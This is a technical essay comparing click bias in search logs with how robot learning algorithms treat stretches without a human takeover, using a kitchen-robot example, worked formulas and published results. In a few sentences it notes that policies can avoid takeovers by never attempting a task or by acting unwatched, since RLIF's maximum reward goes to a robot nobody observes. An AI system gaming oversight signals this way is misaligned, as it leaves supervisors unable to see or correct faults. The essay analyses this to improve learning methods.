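# Lessons from implicit-feedback bias in search and recommendation for robots that learn from human takeovers

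## Clicks, takeovers and the meanings of silence

A system that uses implicit feedback infers people's preferences from what they do or don't do, rather than from ratings they give. Search engines and recommender systems (software that picks songs, films or products for a user) have relied on implicit feedback for about two decades, because people click, watch and buy far more often than they rate things. Robots have begun to learn from similar evidence. A person watches the robot work and takes control when something goes wrong, and engineers use records of the takeovers and the long stretches between them to improve the robot's behaviour.

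In both search and robot learning, engineers have to interpret the times when the person did nothing. Search researchers learned that a missing click does not mean a rejected result, and they built corrections for this. It is unclear whether those corrections would also work for a robot whose supervisor does not take over, and no published paper appears to compare the two settings in full. The comparison below therefore rests on arguments from both literatures.

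*Evaluation of Interactive Machine Learning Systems* (2018) notes that the distinction between implicit and explicit feedback comes from information retrieval, the study of search. People give explicit feedback by entering a judgement through an interface built for the purpose, knowing that the system will use it. They give implicit feedback while doing their own task, and may not know that a machine infers anything from what they do, let alone from what they don't do.

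### The search engine and its log

*Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback* (Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel, 2016) describes a search engine log that holds the user's query, the ranking the user saw, and a one for each result the user clicked or a zero for each result the user didn't. Most entries are zeros. Engineers want to know each result's relevance, meaning whether it would serve this user's need, but the log doesn't record that or whether the user looked at the result.

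Researchers call that looking *examination*. An item's *propensity* is the probability that the system would receive feedback on it, which here is the probability of examination. Users look at the top of a list more than at the bottom, and this contributes to position bias, the tendency of higher-ranked results to get more clicks regardless of relevance. If a result has a propensity of 0.1, nine out of ten users who would have wanted it never see it, and the log records a zero for each of them.

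### The robot and its supervisor

A robot's sensors measure its body and surroundings, its *policy* chooses an action based on those measurements, and its motors carry the action out, in a repeating loop. The policy is usually a neural network. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that must find a cup, wash it and put it in a given place, and whose gripper may close without securing the cup. *MILE* (Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2025) describes a hypothetical household robot that leaves the factory with a mediocre policy and improves while its owner watches it load the dishwasher. The examples here use a similar kitchen robot.

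A *takeover* is the supervisor seizing control of the robot or stopping it. *Silence* is a stretch of robot operation without a takeover. Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, study the emergency stop, which shows that a behaviour should not continue but not what the robot should have done instead. In other takeovers, the supervisor guides the arm, for example to put a plate where it belongs. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Expert Intervention Learning*, treat the supervisor's movements as explicit feedback and the timing of the takeover as implicit feedback. Only the timing has a counterpart in a click log.

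All of this assumes *human-gated control*, in which the person decides when control changes hands. *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) describes the supervisor as a gate between the human's policy and the robot's. The supervisor takes control when it seems necessary and decides when to hand it back. In the paper's car experiments, the driver took over by turning the steering wheel and returned control by pressing a button.

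The alternative is robot-gated control, in which the robot's software requests help when some measure, such as its estimate of risk, crosses a threshold. *ThriftyDAgger* (2021) and *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (2025) both use this approach so that the supervisor doesn't have to watch continuously. Under human-gated control, someone is at least supposed to be watching, but a supervisor told to wait for a request may be in another room. In that case, the lack of a takeover mostly reflects the software's threshold rather than anyone's judgement of the behaviour.

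### How the two settings line up

| | Search and recommendation | Supervised robot |
|---|---|---|
| What the person faces | A result in a ranked list | A piece of the robot's behaviour |
| The act | Click | Takeover |
| No act | Missing click | Silence |
| The quality that prompts the act | Relevance | Unacceptable behaviour |
| Examination | The user looked at the result | The supervisor noticed the behaviour in time to act |
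| The tempting reading of no act | The result is irrelevant | The supervisor approves |
| What happens when that reading is wrong | A good result counts as bad | A bad behaviour counts as good |

This section pairs takeovers with clicks because both are acts, and an act carries information that inaction lacks. Someone who clicked on a result must have come across it, and someone who grabbed the arm because a glass was tipping must have noticed the glass. If a person did nothing, we can't tell from that whether they noticed the result or the glass. One could instead pair takeovers with rejections, since a click counts in favor of a result and a takeover counts against what the robot was doing.

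In the simplest account that Joachims and colleagues give, a user clicks exactly when the user has examined the result and finds it relevant. Saito, Yaginuma and colleagues (2019), in *Unbiased Recommender Learning from Missing-Not-At-Random Implicit Feedback*, adopt the same rule for recommender systems, with exposure to an item in place of examination. Write each quantity as one or zero:

click = examined × relevant

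The robot version, by analogy, is

takeover = examined × unacceptable

The sign is reversed because unacceptability occupies the same place in one line as relevance does in the other. Engineers want the search engine to produce more of what draws clicks and the robot to produce less of what draws takeovers.

Examination is a stricter condition for the robot because the supervisor has to look early enough to intervene. A search user can click on a result a minute after seeing it, but a supervisor who looks up as a cup hits the floor sees the failure too late to prevent it. Robot behaviour is also continuous, so somebody has to decide where one piece of it ends, whereas search results are already separate items on a page.

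### What a missing click can mean

A user may not have clicked on an item because they never saw it. Liang, McInerney and colleagues (2015), in *Modeling User Exposure in Recommendation*, describe the crux of learning from implicit data: users click on what they like, but "we do not know why an item is unclicked". A listener who loves a band may have left half its songs unplayed because they never came up. *BPR* (2012), on ranking items from purchases and similar records, describes the items a user has not bought as a mixture of those the user does not want and those they might buy later.

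The user may also have seen the item and rejected it, which the naive method always assumes and which is sometimes true. In *Queries without Clicks*, Stamou and Efthimiadis (2009) asked 38 postgraduate students to explain their behaviour after each search they made in a day, 908 searches in all. About 13 per cent of the searches ended without a click. In roughly a third of those, the results seemed irrelevant. In nearly half, the students had never intended to click, for example because they were checking a spelling or whether a new page had appeared. In the rest, the search returned nothing, the student already knew the results, or something interrupted them. The sample is small and unusual, and the study covers whole pages of results rather than single results, but it shows that users have many different reasons for not clicking.

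Finally, the user may already have what they came for. Li and Tokuda (2009), in *Good Abandonment in Mobile and PC Internet Search*, use "good abandonment" for a search in which the results page itself meets the user's need without a click. However, *Leaving So Soon?* reports that one in five abandoned searches had nothing to do with satisfaction. The problem has grown since search engines began to show AI-written answers above the results. According to Pew Research Center figures for March 2025, reported by Fortune (2025), 8 per cent of Google users who saw such a summary clicked on an ordinary result, and users who saw none clicked nearly twice as often. The click record is the same whether the summary satisfied the user or the user gave up.

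### What silence can mean

*Approval* means that the supervisor saw the behaviour and judged it good enough to continue. For example, the kitchen robot lowers a plate into the rack at a slight angle, and the owner sees that the plate will still come clean and doesn't intervene. Even real approval means only that the behaviour was acceptable. Pronovost and colleagues point out that many poor behaviours avoid takeovers. In their example, a supervisor stops a simulated spacecraft only when it descends too fast near the ground, so the spacecraft can avoid every stop by never landing.

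The supervisor may instead have *tolerated* the behaviour. An owner who sees a robot tug three times at a stuck drawer may wait in case it solves the problem itself. Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026), in *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, watched 27 people supervise a simulated robot exploring tunnels. One participant let it sit against a wall for 10 to 20 seconds because it sometimes freed itself after that long, and more experienced operators generally gave it more time. Participants could take over only once per run, which may have encouraged waiting. Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-OIL*, likewise describe people who step in when progress stalls but let single poor actions go by. In *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2018), where a robot handled bottles and a glass cup, people became less likely to step in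 as they came to trust it, so their silence partly reflected the robot's past record and not only its current movement.

A person may stay silent because the behaviour went *unseen*. For example, the owner may be reading a message while the robot sets a glass down with a third of its base over the edge of the counter. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, warn that people who supervise a working robot may pay less attention than people who are teaching one. People who are watching can also miss a mistake. In one tunnel in Jiang and colleagues' study, the robot chose a long passage it had already explored over a short new one, and only a few of the participants recognised the mistake, though all of them were there to watch the robot.

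Sometimes the supervisor *noticed too late*. A wet glass slides out of the gripper and breaks before the owner can reach the stop button. Kelly and colleagues concede in a footnote that their method does not suit settings where the expert cannot quickly identify and react to danger, and *Fighting Failures with FIRE* (2020) lists the need for a vigilant, fast-reacting human as an obvious limitation of learning from takeovers. Even when the owner does take over, if they need a second to react, the log records the second containing the fault as silence.

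The fault may also have been *not worth the effort of a takeover*. If the robot drops a fork in the spoon compartment while the owner has both hands in dough, the owner can move the fork later. Korkmaz and Bıyık include this effort in their probabilistic model of when a supervisor takes over: the harder it is to step in, the larger the fault has to be before anyone does. They also observe that people would more readily stop a robot rushing towards a glass jar at the edge of a countertop than towards a plastic one, so the same careless movement can draw a takeover or silence depending on what is in its path. In research on data retrieval, *Bsmooth* (2016) raises the similar question of whether a person who accepts a default choice is satisfied with it or merely indifferent, though in its own experiments implicit and explicit choices came out fairly close.

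### The same error with the sign reversed

Reading silence as approval applies the first of these five meanings to every case. Some robotics researchers do this openly. Korkmaz and Bıyık write that choosing not to intervene means the robot's actions "were already good enough", and Spencer and colleagues assume the same whenever the expert is not in control. Wang and colleagues identify the idea that a lack of intervention amounts to an endorsement as one of the assumptions behind current methods. Silence probably did come close to approval in Spencer and colleagues' experiments, where the human supervisor was trained to take over consistently and watched a small car on runs of 50 to 70 steps. The assumption is less safe when the supervisor is an owner cooking dinner beside the robot.

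Treating silence as approval is the same logical error as treating a missing click as irrelevance. A missing click implies only that the result was not both examined and relevant, and silence implies only that the robot's action was not both examined and unacceptable. Concluding that the result was irrelevant, or that the action was acceptable, is valid only if the person was certain to have examined it.

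A little arithmetic shows how much depends on this. Let *u* be the share of behaviours that are unacceptable and *e* the chance that the supervisor notices a given behaviour in time. If the supervisor takes over exactly when an unacceptable behaviour gets noticed, the chance that a behaviour was unacceptable despite silence is

*u*(1 − *e*) / (1 − *ue*)

Suppose that one behaviour in five is unacceptable. If the supervisor notices everything, silence lowers the chance of a fault from 20 per cent to zero. If the supervisor notices half of what happens, silence lowers it to about 11 per cent, and if the supervisor notices nothing, it stays at 20 per cent. Silence is evidence of good behaviour, but its strength depends on how much the supervisor notices, which the robot's log does not record. The same formula gives the chance that an unclicked result was relevant, with relevance in place of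 unacceptability.

Even this formula is probably too optimistic for robots. It leaves out cases where the supervisor noticed a fault but did nothing, either because they tolerated it or because stepping in took too much effort, so knowing *e* exactly would not remove those cases. It also assumes that supervisors are equally likely to notice good and bad behaviour, but people look up at a clatter of plates and not at a hairline crack. When examination depends on the quality that the feedback should reveal, statisticians call this *confounding*.

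If a search engine wrongly treats a missing click as a rejection, it ranks a good page too low and some users have to look harder. Robot training can make the opposite mistake by treating the absence of a takeover as approval. If a robot leaves a glass hanging over the edge of the counter and nobody takes over, that placement goes into the training data as an example of how to put down a glass.

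## How robot learning algorithms label the time without a takeover

The learning algorithm determines whether that glass becomes a training example, because each algorithm has its own rule for labeling or weighting recorded steps. An invented episode of 100 steps makes the rules easy to compare. Each step is one pass through the robot's loop of sensing and acting.

The kitchen robot carries a glass from the drying rack to a shelf. At step 30 it swings the glass within a finger's width of the tap, but the owner is reading a message and doesn't see it. From step 70 the arm drifts towards an open cupboard door. The owner looks up, takes over at step 80 and guides the glass onto the shelf by step 100. The log holds 79 steps by the robot and 21 by the owner. It records when the takeover happened, but not the near miss or that the drift began ten steps before the owner acted.

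### Keeping only the human's steps

HG-DAgger, by Kelly and colleagues, uses the simplest rule. It records an action only while the human has control, so steps 80 to 100 enter the training set and steps 1 to 79 do not. The policy then learns by *behavioural cloning*, which trains it to output the action the person took in the same situation. In the driving experiments, training started with 10,000 labels from ordinary demonstrations, and most of the five later rounds added 2,000 labels recorded during human control.

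The near miss at step 30 does no harm under this rule, because the policy isn't trained on it. Kelly and colleagues did use the timing of takeovers to help judge where the finished policy could be trusted. They logged how uncertain the policy was at each takeover and computed a risk threshold from the later entries.

### Expert Intervention Learning

Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues proposed using the robot's own steps as well in *Learning from Interventions* (2020). They called the method Expert Intervention Learning (EIL) and gave a fuller account a year later.

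EIL assumes that the expert regards some combinations of situation and action, called the region *G*, as good enough. The expert leaves the robot alone while it stays in *G*, even if the expert would have acted differently, and takes over to bring it back as soon as it leaves.

With this assumption, the timing of a takeover is enough to label every step. In the experiments, Spencer and colleagues marked the last 15 robot steps before a takeover as bad and all earlier ones as good enough. Under this rule, steps 1 to 64 of the kitchen episode are good enough, steps 65 to 79 are bad, and steps 80 to 100 are actions to imitate. The near miss at step 30 therefore counts as good enough, and steps 65 to 69 count as bad even though the arm had not yet begun to drift.

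The 15-step window does not fit well with the assumption that experts take over the moment the robot leaves *G*. If they did, there would be no run of bad steps to mark. Spencer and colleagues justify the number by saying that their robot, a small car, planned 15 steps ahead, about three metres, and had usually been considering a bad state for that long before reaching it. They say that the expert's reaction time was usually much shorter. EIL can also mark the first few human steps as bad situations while still imitating the human's actions in them, because the robot may have left the person in a bad position. The car experiments did not use this option.

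The robot learns a score function *Q*(*s*, *a*), which gives the cost of taking action *a* in situation *s*, and it always picks the action with the lowest cost. With a threshold *B*, which the experiments set to zero, the labels become three constraints:

- for a good-enough step, *Q*(*s*, *a*) ≤ *B*
- for a bad step, *Q*(*s*, *a*) > *B*
- for a human step, *Q*(*s*, *a*) < *Q*(*s*, *a*′) for every other action *a*′

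Counting broken constraints gives a total that jumps as the parameters change, which makes it hard to minimise. EIL therefore uses *hinge losses*, which are zero when a constraint holds and grow in proportion to the violation when it doesn't:

- good enough: max(0, *Q*(*s*, *a*) − *B*)
- bad: max(0, *B* − *Q*(*s*, *a*))
- human: the sum over other actions *a*′ of max(0, *Q*(*s*, *a*) − *Q*(*s*, *a*′))

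If the score function gives step 30 a cost of −0.4, the loss there is zero. If it gives step 75 the same cost, the loss is 0.4, and training raises the cost of that action. The total loss adds the first two terms, which use the timing of the takeover, to the third, which uses the person's actions. A constant λ sets the balance between timing and actions, and the car experiments used λ = 1.

Spencer and colleagues prove a guarantee for this procedure. In each round of training, the robot runs under supervision, and then the algorithm refits the score function to all the data so far. *Regret* is the difference between the average loss over these rounds and the average loss of the best single score function chosen with hindsight. If the loss is convex in the parameters (bowl-shaped, so that any local minimum is also the lowest point), refitting drives the regret towards zero as rounds accumulate.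 The car's score function was a weighted sum of features, which meets this condition, but a neural network generally does not. Under the theorem, at least one policy in the sequence has an expected loss no greater than the average loss of that best single function plus the regret. This expected loss is measured over the situations the policy itself brings about, which matters because a robot that makes small errors drifts into situations its teacher never demonstrated.

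The same theorem applies to either half of the loss on its own. EIL can learn from emergency stops using only the timing terms. If it uses only the human term, it becomes HG-DAgger, and the guarantee covers only how well the robot imitates recoveries.

However, the guarantee only covers agreement with the labels. If the owner failed to notice a near miss, a policy that repeats it still satisfies the good-enough constraint. The hinge losses in the paper also have no margin, so a score function that equals *B* everywhere has zero loss on all three constraints, even though it doesn't distinguish good behavior from bad. A low loss is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, and the experiments matter more than the theorem.

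### EIL with attentive, passive and inconsistent experts

The one-tenth-scale car chose among 64 short manoeuvres, and the human expert took over to prevent collisions and jerky steering. The researchers counted the samples each algorithm needed before the car consistently took a sharp right turn without colliding, and then measured its driving after 24 rounds.

| | Expert samples | All samples | Jerkiness | Mean distance to obstacles |
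|---|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 223 | 560 | 0.0217 | 0.437 m |
| EIL | 311 | 1,120 | 0.0135 | 0.396 m |
| Behavioural cloning | over 1,680 | over 1,680 | 0.0090 | 0.341 m |
| Human driver | – | – | 0.0114 | 0.675 m |

HG-DAgger learned to avoid collisions sooner, with 28 per cent fewer expert samples and half as many samples overall. EIL drove more smoothly, with jerkiness close to the human's, while HG-DAgger's was almost twice the human's. Spencer and colleagues give a plausible reason. People take over when the car is in trouble, so a dataset of takeovers consists largely of swerves, and a car that trains on swerves will weave. EIL also trained on the smooth stretches before the trouble. Low jerkiness alone doesn't show that a car drives well, since behavioural cloning produced the smoothest car and it never learned to avoid collisions. The paper gives no spread for these figures,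 so it is hard to tell how much they would vary across repeated experiments.

In simulation, EIL needed the fewest samples by either count. But the simulated expert scored each of the robot's actions and took over whenever the score passed a threshold, so EIL's assumption was true by construction.

The researchers then changed the expert's threshold for taking over. An expert who took over at the slightest fault used up samples and kept the car out of the varied situations it needed to learn from. With a passive expert, who almost never took over, the car failed to learn, which Spencer and colleagues attribute to a lack of corrections and demonstrations. EIL probably made this worse, since every fault the passive expert let pass was labeled good enough.

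To test inconsistent experts, Spencer and colleagues used a simulated racing game in which the car had to learn from the screen image. The expert was a neural network that often gave very different scores to situations that looked alike, so some bad situations were labeled good and some good ones bad. EIL learned quickly at first and then stopped improving, which they take as a sign of how a novice supervisor might affect the system. HG-DAgger also stopped improving, even though it ignores the steps without a takeover, so wrong labels on those steps can't be the whole explanation.

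The expert in each simulation scored every action and never looked away. The passive expert tolerated the faults, and the racing expert scored erratically. We therefore can't tell from these results how well EIL handles a fault that nobody saw, like the one at step 30.

### Weighting steps by type

Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation*, kept the robot's steps for a different reason, which was to hold the new policy close to the one the person supervised. If training discards those steps, the new policy may behave quite differently and make new mistakes where nobody has recorded a correction.

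Their algorithm, Intervention Weighted Regression, imitates both the robot and the human, but draws half of its training samples from each. The kitchen episode has 79 robot steps and 21 human steps, so each human step counts about 3.8 times as much as a robot step. The robot still learns to copy its action at step 30, but with less weight than the owner's corrections.

Mandlekar and colleagues tested this on a simulated arm that people supervised through a web browser and steered with a phone. When one operator supervised the threading of a rod through a ring, the final policy succeeded in 87 per cent of trials, against 75 per cent for HG-DAgger. On a coffee-machine task with three operators, the figures were 88 and 70 per cent. To separate the algorithm's effect from the data's, the researchers also trained every method on the same three threading datasets. Adding the robot's steps gained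 3 to 5 percentage points over HG-DAgger, and rebalancing the data to give those steps less weight gained another 1 to 10.

*Robot Learning on the Job* (Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues, 2022) divides the steps more finely. Its system, Sirius, distinguishes demonstrations, human steps during a takeover, the 15 robot steps before a takeover, and all other robot steps. Each type's weight is its intended share of the training data divided by its actual share. Sirius raises takeover steps to half of the total, leaves demonstrations at their actual share, sets the 15 steps before a takeover to zero, and gives the remaining share to the other robot steps.

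If the kitchen episode were the whole dataset, Sirius would give each takeover step a weight of 0.50/0.21, or about 2.4. Steps 65 to 79 would get zero, and steps 1 to 64 would each get 0.50/0.64, or about 0.78. On the same scale, Intervention Weighted Regression would give every robot step 0.63. Sirius puts more weight on the earlier steps without a takeover, including the near miss, because it removes the steps just before the takeover.

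Sirius and EIL both use a window of 15 steps, but for different reasons. Liu and colleagues observed that their operator took about two seconds to react, or roughly 15 robot actions. On a robot that acts 20 times a second, 15 steps would cover only three quarters of a second, so neither number should be copied to a new robot without checking.

The window helped, as success rates fell on both simulated tasks when Liu and colleagues treated those 15 steps like any other robot steps. Overall, they report that Sirius beat earlier methods by 8 per cent in simulation and 27 per cent on a real arm, but a single operator supervised each task and the real-arm results come from one training run per method.

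### A penalty at the takeover

Weighted imitation can leave out a bad step, but it can't teach the policy to avoid it. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) instead uses reinforcement learning, in which each step earns a numerical reward and the policy learns to collect as much reward as possible over time. The step just before a takeover earns −1 and every other step earns 0. In the kitchen episode, step 79 earns −1 and the other 99 steps, including the owner's, earn 0.

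Reinforcement learning then counts the penalty against earlier actions, because an action's value includes the rewards that follow it, usually with a discount for delay. With a discount of 0.99 per step, the rewards from step 65 onwards add up to −0.87 and those from step 30 onwards to −0.61. The near miss does not affect the second figure, since a harmless action at step 31 gets almost the same value. The algorithm needs many episodes to learn which actions tend to precede takeovers.

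RLIF doesn't require the person's corrections to be good. Luo and colleagues give the example of a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision. The car should learn to avoid that situation, which it won't learn by copying the braking. RLIF's assumption about timing is also looser than EIL's, requiring only that people are more likely to take over when the robot acts badly.

They tested this with simulated experts who took over about 95 per cent of the time when their own action looked clearly better than the robot's, and about 5 per cent of the time otherwise. On a task in which a robotic hand turns a pen, RLIF averaged 78 on a scale where a reference expert scores 100. It averaged 35 when takeovers came at random, and HG-DAgger averaged 54. On a simulated hopping robot, RLIF averaged 109 and still reached 91 with random takeovers, so its success on that task depended less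 on when the experts took over. With a real person supervising, a robot arm learned to fit a peg into a tight hole every time in six rounds, which took 20 minutes.

The highest reward a policy can get under this scheme is zero, and a robot gets it if its supervisor never watches and so never takes over.

| | Steps 1–64 | Steps 65–79 | Steps 80–100 (human) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | Discard | Discard | Imitate |
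| EIL | Good enough | Bad | Imitate |
| Intervention Weighted Regression | Imitate, weight 0.63 | Imitate, weight 0.63 | Imitate, weight 2.4 |
| Sirius | Imitate, weight 0.78 | Weight 0 | Imitate, weight 2.4 |
| RLIF | Reward 0 | Reward 0, then −1 at step 79 | Reward 0 |

### The case for using silence

Four of these five rules treat the unseen near miss as acceptable to some degree, but Spencer and colleagues argue that discarding the robot's steps, as HG-DAgger does, is not a safer alternative. Their counterexample can be adapted to the kitchen. Suppose the robot can carry the glass along the edge of the counter or along the middle. Whenever it goes along the edge, the owner takes over and steers the glass inwards. HG-DAgger records only the steering. A policy that always chooses the edge and then steers inwards as the owner did has a loss of zero, even though the owner has to take over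 in every episode. A policy that chooses the middle also has a loss of zero, so training does not favour either one. The robot learns to recover from the edge, but not to avoid it. EIL favours the middle because it labels the move towards the edge as bad.

The objection is fair, but the counterexample leaves out the demonstrations that HG-DAgger starts from. If the owner had first shown the robot the middle route, there would be no tie. The danger is greatest in situations that few demonstrations cover.

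In the counterexample, the robot learns what to avoid from the step just before the takeover, which the owner's reaction showed to be bad. EIL also needs examples of good behaviour, because without them a score function could satisfy every bad label by scoring every action as bad. The long stretches without a takeover supply these examples, but demonstrations could supply some of them instead.

EIL's use of silence is justified only on the assumption that the expert takes over as soon as the robot leaves the good-enough region. The expert would have to notice every departure, act at once and apply the same standard each time. In the previous section's formula, this assumption sets *e*, the chance of noticing, to one.

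People do not behave quite as these algorithms assume. Besides the two-second delay that Liu and colleagues observed, *TimelyDAgger* (2026) describes a cable-insertion task in which an expert who took over late had to spend some of the correction time realigning the connector before trying again. Teegavarapu and colleagues logged eight people supervising a simulated robot on three tasks. Using an estimate of each action's long-term value, they found that the person's action was better than the robot's in only 52 to 70 per cent of corrections. So even the human steps, which HG-DAgger treats as entirely correct, are noisy.

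Mandlekar and colleagues argue for keeping the robot's steps because the new policy should stay near the old one, where corrections exist. Their argument doesn't depend on the supervisor having approved of those steps. But the algorithm still trains the policy to repeat step 30, so the reason for keeping it makes little practical difference.

Using only successful episodes guards against some silent faults. Liu and colleagues' data contained only episodes in which the robot and the operator together completed the task, and Mandlekar and colleagues likewise recorded completed tasks. Such data would exclude a silent fault that ruined the task, but would still include one that left the task intact, such as the swing past the tap.

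There is also some evidence that training needs less data without takeovers than robots collect. Liu and colleagues limited the memory for two simulated tasks to 500 episodes and compared ways of choosing which episodes to delete. Deleting those with the fewest takeovers worked as well as keeping everything, or better, even though it left only 15 per cent of the data for one task. Training also converged twice as fast. This shows that additional episodes with few takeovers eventually add little, but it doesn't show that they are misleading.

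### Rules in use in 2025 and 2026

HG-DAgger's rule is still common, especially for *vision-language-action models*, which are large networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. *EXPO-FT* (2026) calls the rule a natural choice for such models because it is simple, but notes that it can't learn from the robot's own imperfect experience. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) applies the rule across many robots with a stricter filter. Its policy predicts actions in short sequences, or chunks, and a chunk counts only if a person supplied every action in it. The algorithm also drops the first few chunks of each takeover. *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (2026) uses HG-DAgger as a baseline and adds comparisons between the person's action and the one the robot would have taken.

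Intervention Weighted Regression, Sirius and RLIF are still standard baselines. Korkmaz and Bıyık tested their method against all three and against HG-DAgger. They objected that none of the existing rules models why the supervisor did not take over. *ARMADA* (2025) reports that its system cut the takeover rate by 23.3 percentage points over two rounds of retraining, compared with 8.8 points for Sirius.

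Later work seems to have taken up EIL's three constraints less than its idea that the moments before a takeover are suspect. *Res-HIL* (Iavorskaia, Dietz and colleagues, 2026) combines that idea with RLIF's penalty. It subtracts a penalty from the reward of several steps before a takeover. The penalty is smaller for earlier steps, because it is less certain that they contributed to the trouble. In the kitchen episode, step 79 would lose the most, step 78 a little less, and so on back to the start of the window. Only the first few takeovers in an episode trigger penalties, so that the penalties in an episode with many corrections don't outweigh the reward for finishing the task. *Res-HIL* also draws equal numbers of training samples from the robot's online experience and from a store of human data, much as Mandlekar and colleagues did.

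Other recent rules rely less on the supervisor and more on the task's outcome. *Hierarchical Advantage Weighting for Online RL Fine-Tuning of VLAs* (2026) gives demonstrations and takeover steps a weight of one by default, and the robot's steps in failed attempts a weight of zero. In successful attempts, the algorithm calculates a weight for each step.

*HELP* (2026) cuts the robot's own runs into segments and keeps those that made progress or recovered from an error. It drops idle segments and those that led to failure, because its developers found no reliable way to use failures as negative examples with their training method. But it still treats the absence of a takeover as a label when it trains a separate network to predict when a takeover is due. That network's examples of moments that need no takeover come from ordinary autonomous operation.

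*Graph-Reweighted Behavior Cloning with Human Interventions for Precise Robotic Manipulation* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) goes furthest in this direction. It links similar situations from all recorded episodes into a graph and calculates the smallest number of steps from each situation to success. A chunk of actions gets a positive weight if it shortened that distance without a serious setback on the way, and otherwise it gets zero. The weight doesn't depend on whether a person or the robot was in control, or on whether anyone objected. To check the measure, the researchers hand-picked 100 stretches of successful episodes in which the robot or its operator had gone wrong. The measure showed a loss of progress in 92 of them. Policies trained this way reached 91 per cent success after a few rounds.

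A measure of progress can detect a detour without a takeover that EIL would have labeled good enough. It would probably not detect the near miss at step 30, because the glass passed the tap without touching it and was closer to the shelf afterwards.

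## Click models: separating what was seen from what was wanted

A search log doesn't record where the user looked, so researchers had to find out by watching people search. Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2005), in *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback*, gave 34 undergraduates ten tasks to complete using Google, such as finding a statistician's home page and locating the tallest mountain in New York. The students wrote their own queries and did not know that the researchers were interested in the results page. An eye-tracker recorded their fixations, the pauses of 200 to 300 milliseconds in which people take in most of what they read. The recordings were usable for 29 students.

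The students looked at the first two results almost equally often and at lower ones less often. Attention fell again after the sixth result or so, because only five or six fitted on the screen without scrolling. They mostly read from top to bottom. Before clicking on the third result, they had looked at the second in 83 per cent of cases and the first in 74 per cent, but at the fourth in only 48 per cent. The tracker missed some looks, since when students clicked on one of the top three results, it recorded a look at that result only 90 to 96 per cent of the time.

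These figures alone can't separate the effect of position from that of quality, because Google tries to put the best results at the top. The researchers therefore ran a second experiment in which they secretly changed the order for some students. The 16 new students with usable eye data didn't suspect anything. Six saw Google's order, five saw the top two results swapped, and five saw the whole list, usually ten results, in reverse.

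Students with the reversed list looked at more results but clicked less, 0.64 times per query instead of 0.80. The average rank of the results they clicked moved from 2.66 to 4.03. It would have stayed at 2.66 if only position mattered, and moved to about 8.3 if only quality mattered, because clicks would have followed the good results down the page. The actual average is roughly a quarter of the way from 2.66 to 8.3. This is a crude gauge, with five students per altered list, but it shows that both position and quality affect clicks, and that position matters a great deal.

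### The examination hypothesis

Search researchers usually express this with the *examination hypothesis*, which Guo, Liu and colleagues (2009), in *Click Chain Model in Web Search*, credit to earlier work by Richardson and colleagues. It puts the rule that a click needs both examination and relevance in terms of probabilities, and assumes that a result's position no longer matters once the user has looked at it:

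P(click) = P(examined) × P(relevant)

P(relevant) is the probability that a user who examines the result finds it relevant and therefore clicks. Suppose that a search engine shows three results to 1,000 people who typed the same query:

| Rank | Result | P(examined) | P(relevant) | Clicks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 1.0 | 0.3 | 300 |
| 2 | B | 0.6 | 0.4 | 240 |
| 3 | C | 0.3 | 0.6 | 180 |

Ranking by clicks puts A first and C last, the reverse of the correct order. An engine that ranked this way would keep A at the top, where it would continue to get the most clicks. Dividing each result's clicks by the number of people who examined it gives the correct order, because C got 180 clicks from 300 people (60%) and A got 300 from 1,000 (30%).

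The missing clicks are also easier to interpret. Of the 820 people who did not click on C, 700 never saw it and only 120 saw it and turned it down, whereas everyone who did not click on A had seen it.

Engineers estimate the two probabilities from the ranks and clicks in the log using a *click model*, which is a probabilistic model of how examination and relevance together produce clicks. Click models differ mainly in what they assume about examination.

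### Examination that depends only on rank

In the *position-based model*, users examine each position with a fixed probability, whatever else is on the page. Chapelle and Zhang (2009), in *A Dynamic Bayesian Network Click Model for Web Search Ranking*, write the probability of a click on result *u* at position *p* as α*ᵤ*β*ₚ*, where α*ᵤ* is the result's relevance and β*ₚ* is the probability that a user examines that position.

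Using the average click rate at each position as β*ₚ* exaggerates how fast attention falls, because the results near the top are also better on average. To separate attention from quality, engineers generally need click data for the same result at several positions.

*Unidentified and Confounded?* (Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke, 2025) describes *two-tower models*, which are closely related to this model and common in industry. One neural network scores a result's relevance from its content, and another scores the circumstances, such as its position and the user's device. During training, the sum of the two scores predicts clicks. The live search engine then ranks results using only the relevance network.

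The position-based model fails when the results around an item affect whether anyone looks at it. Chapelle and Zhang found a clear case in British searches for "myspace". 97 per cent of users clicked on www.myspace.com when it was at the top, but only 11 per cent did when it was second, below uk.myspace.com. Click rates usually fell by about half between the first and second positions, so a position-based model using the 11 per cent figure predicted that the page would get only 21 per cent at the top. The page was just as good in second place, but most users had already found what they wanted in the result above.

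### Examination that stops at the first click

The *cascade model* accounts for this. The user reads from the top, clicks on the first relevant result and leaves. If *r*₁, *r*₂ and so on are the relevance probabilities, the chance of a click on result *i* is

*rᵢ* × (1 − *r*₁) × (1 − *r*₂) × … × (1 − *rᵢ*₋₁)

In the three-result example, A would get 300 clicks from 1,000 people. The other 700 would go on to B, which would get 280 clicks, and the remaining 420 would reach C, which would get 252. The raw counts still put the results in the wrong order. But engineers can now recover C's relevance by dividing its 252 clicks by the 420 searches in which nobody clicked on a higher result, without estimating examination separately. If A were relevant to 90 per cent of users, only 100 people would reach B.

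*An experimental comparison of click position-bias models* (Craswell and Taylor, 2008) tested explanations of position bias by altering a major search engine's rankings and recording how clicks changed. The cascade model best explained clicks at the early ranks. Neither a simple decline in attention down the page nor a group of users who click indiscriminately on the top result explained the data well.

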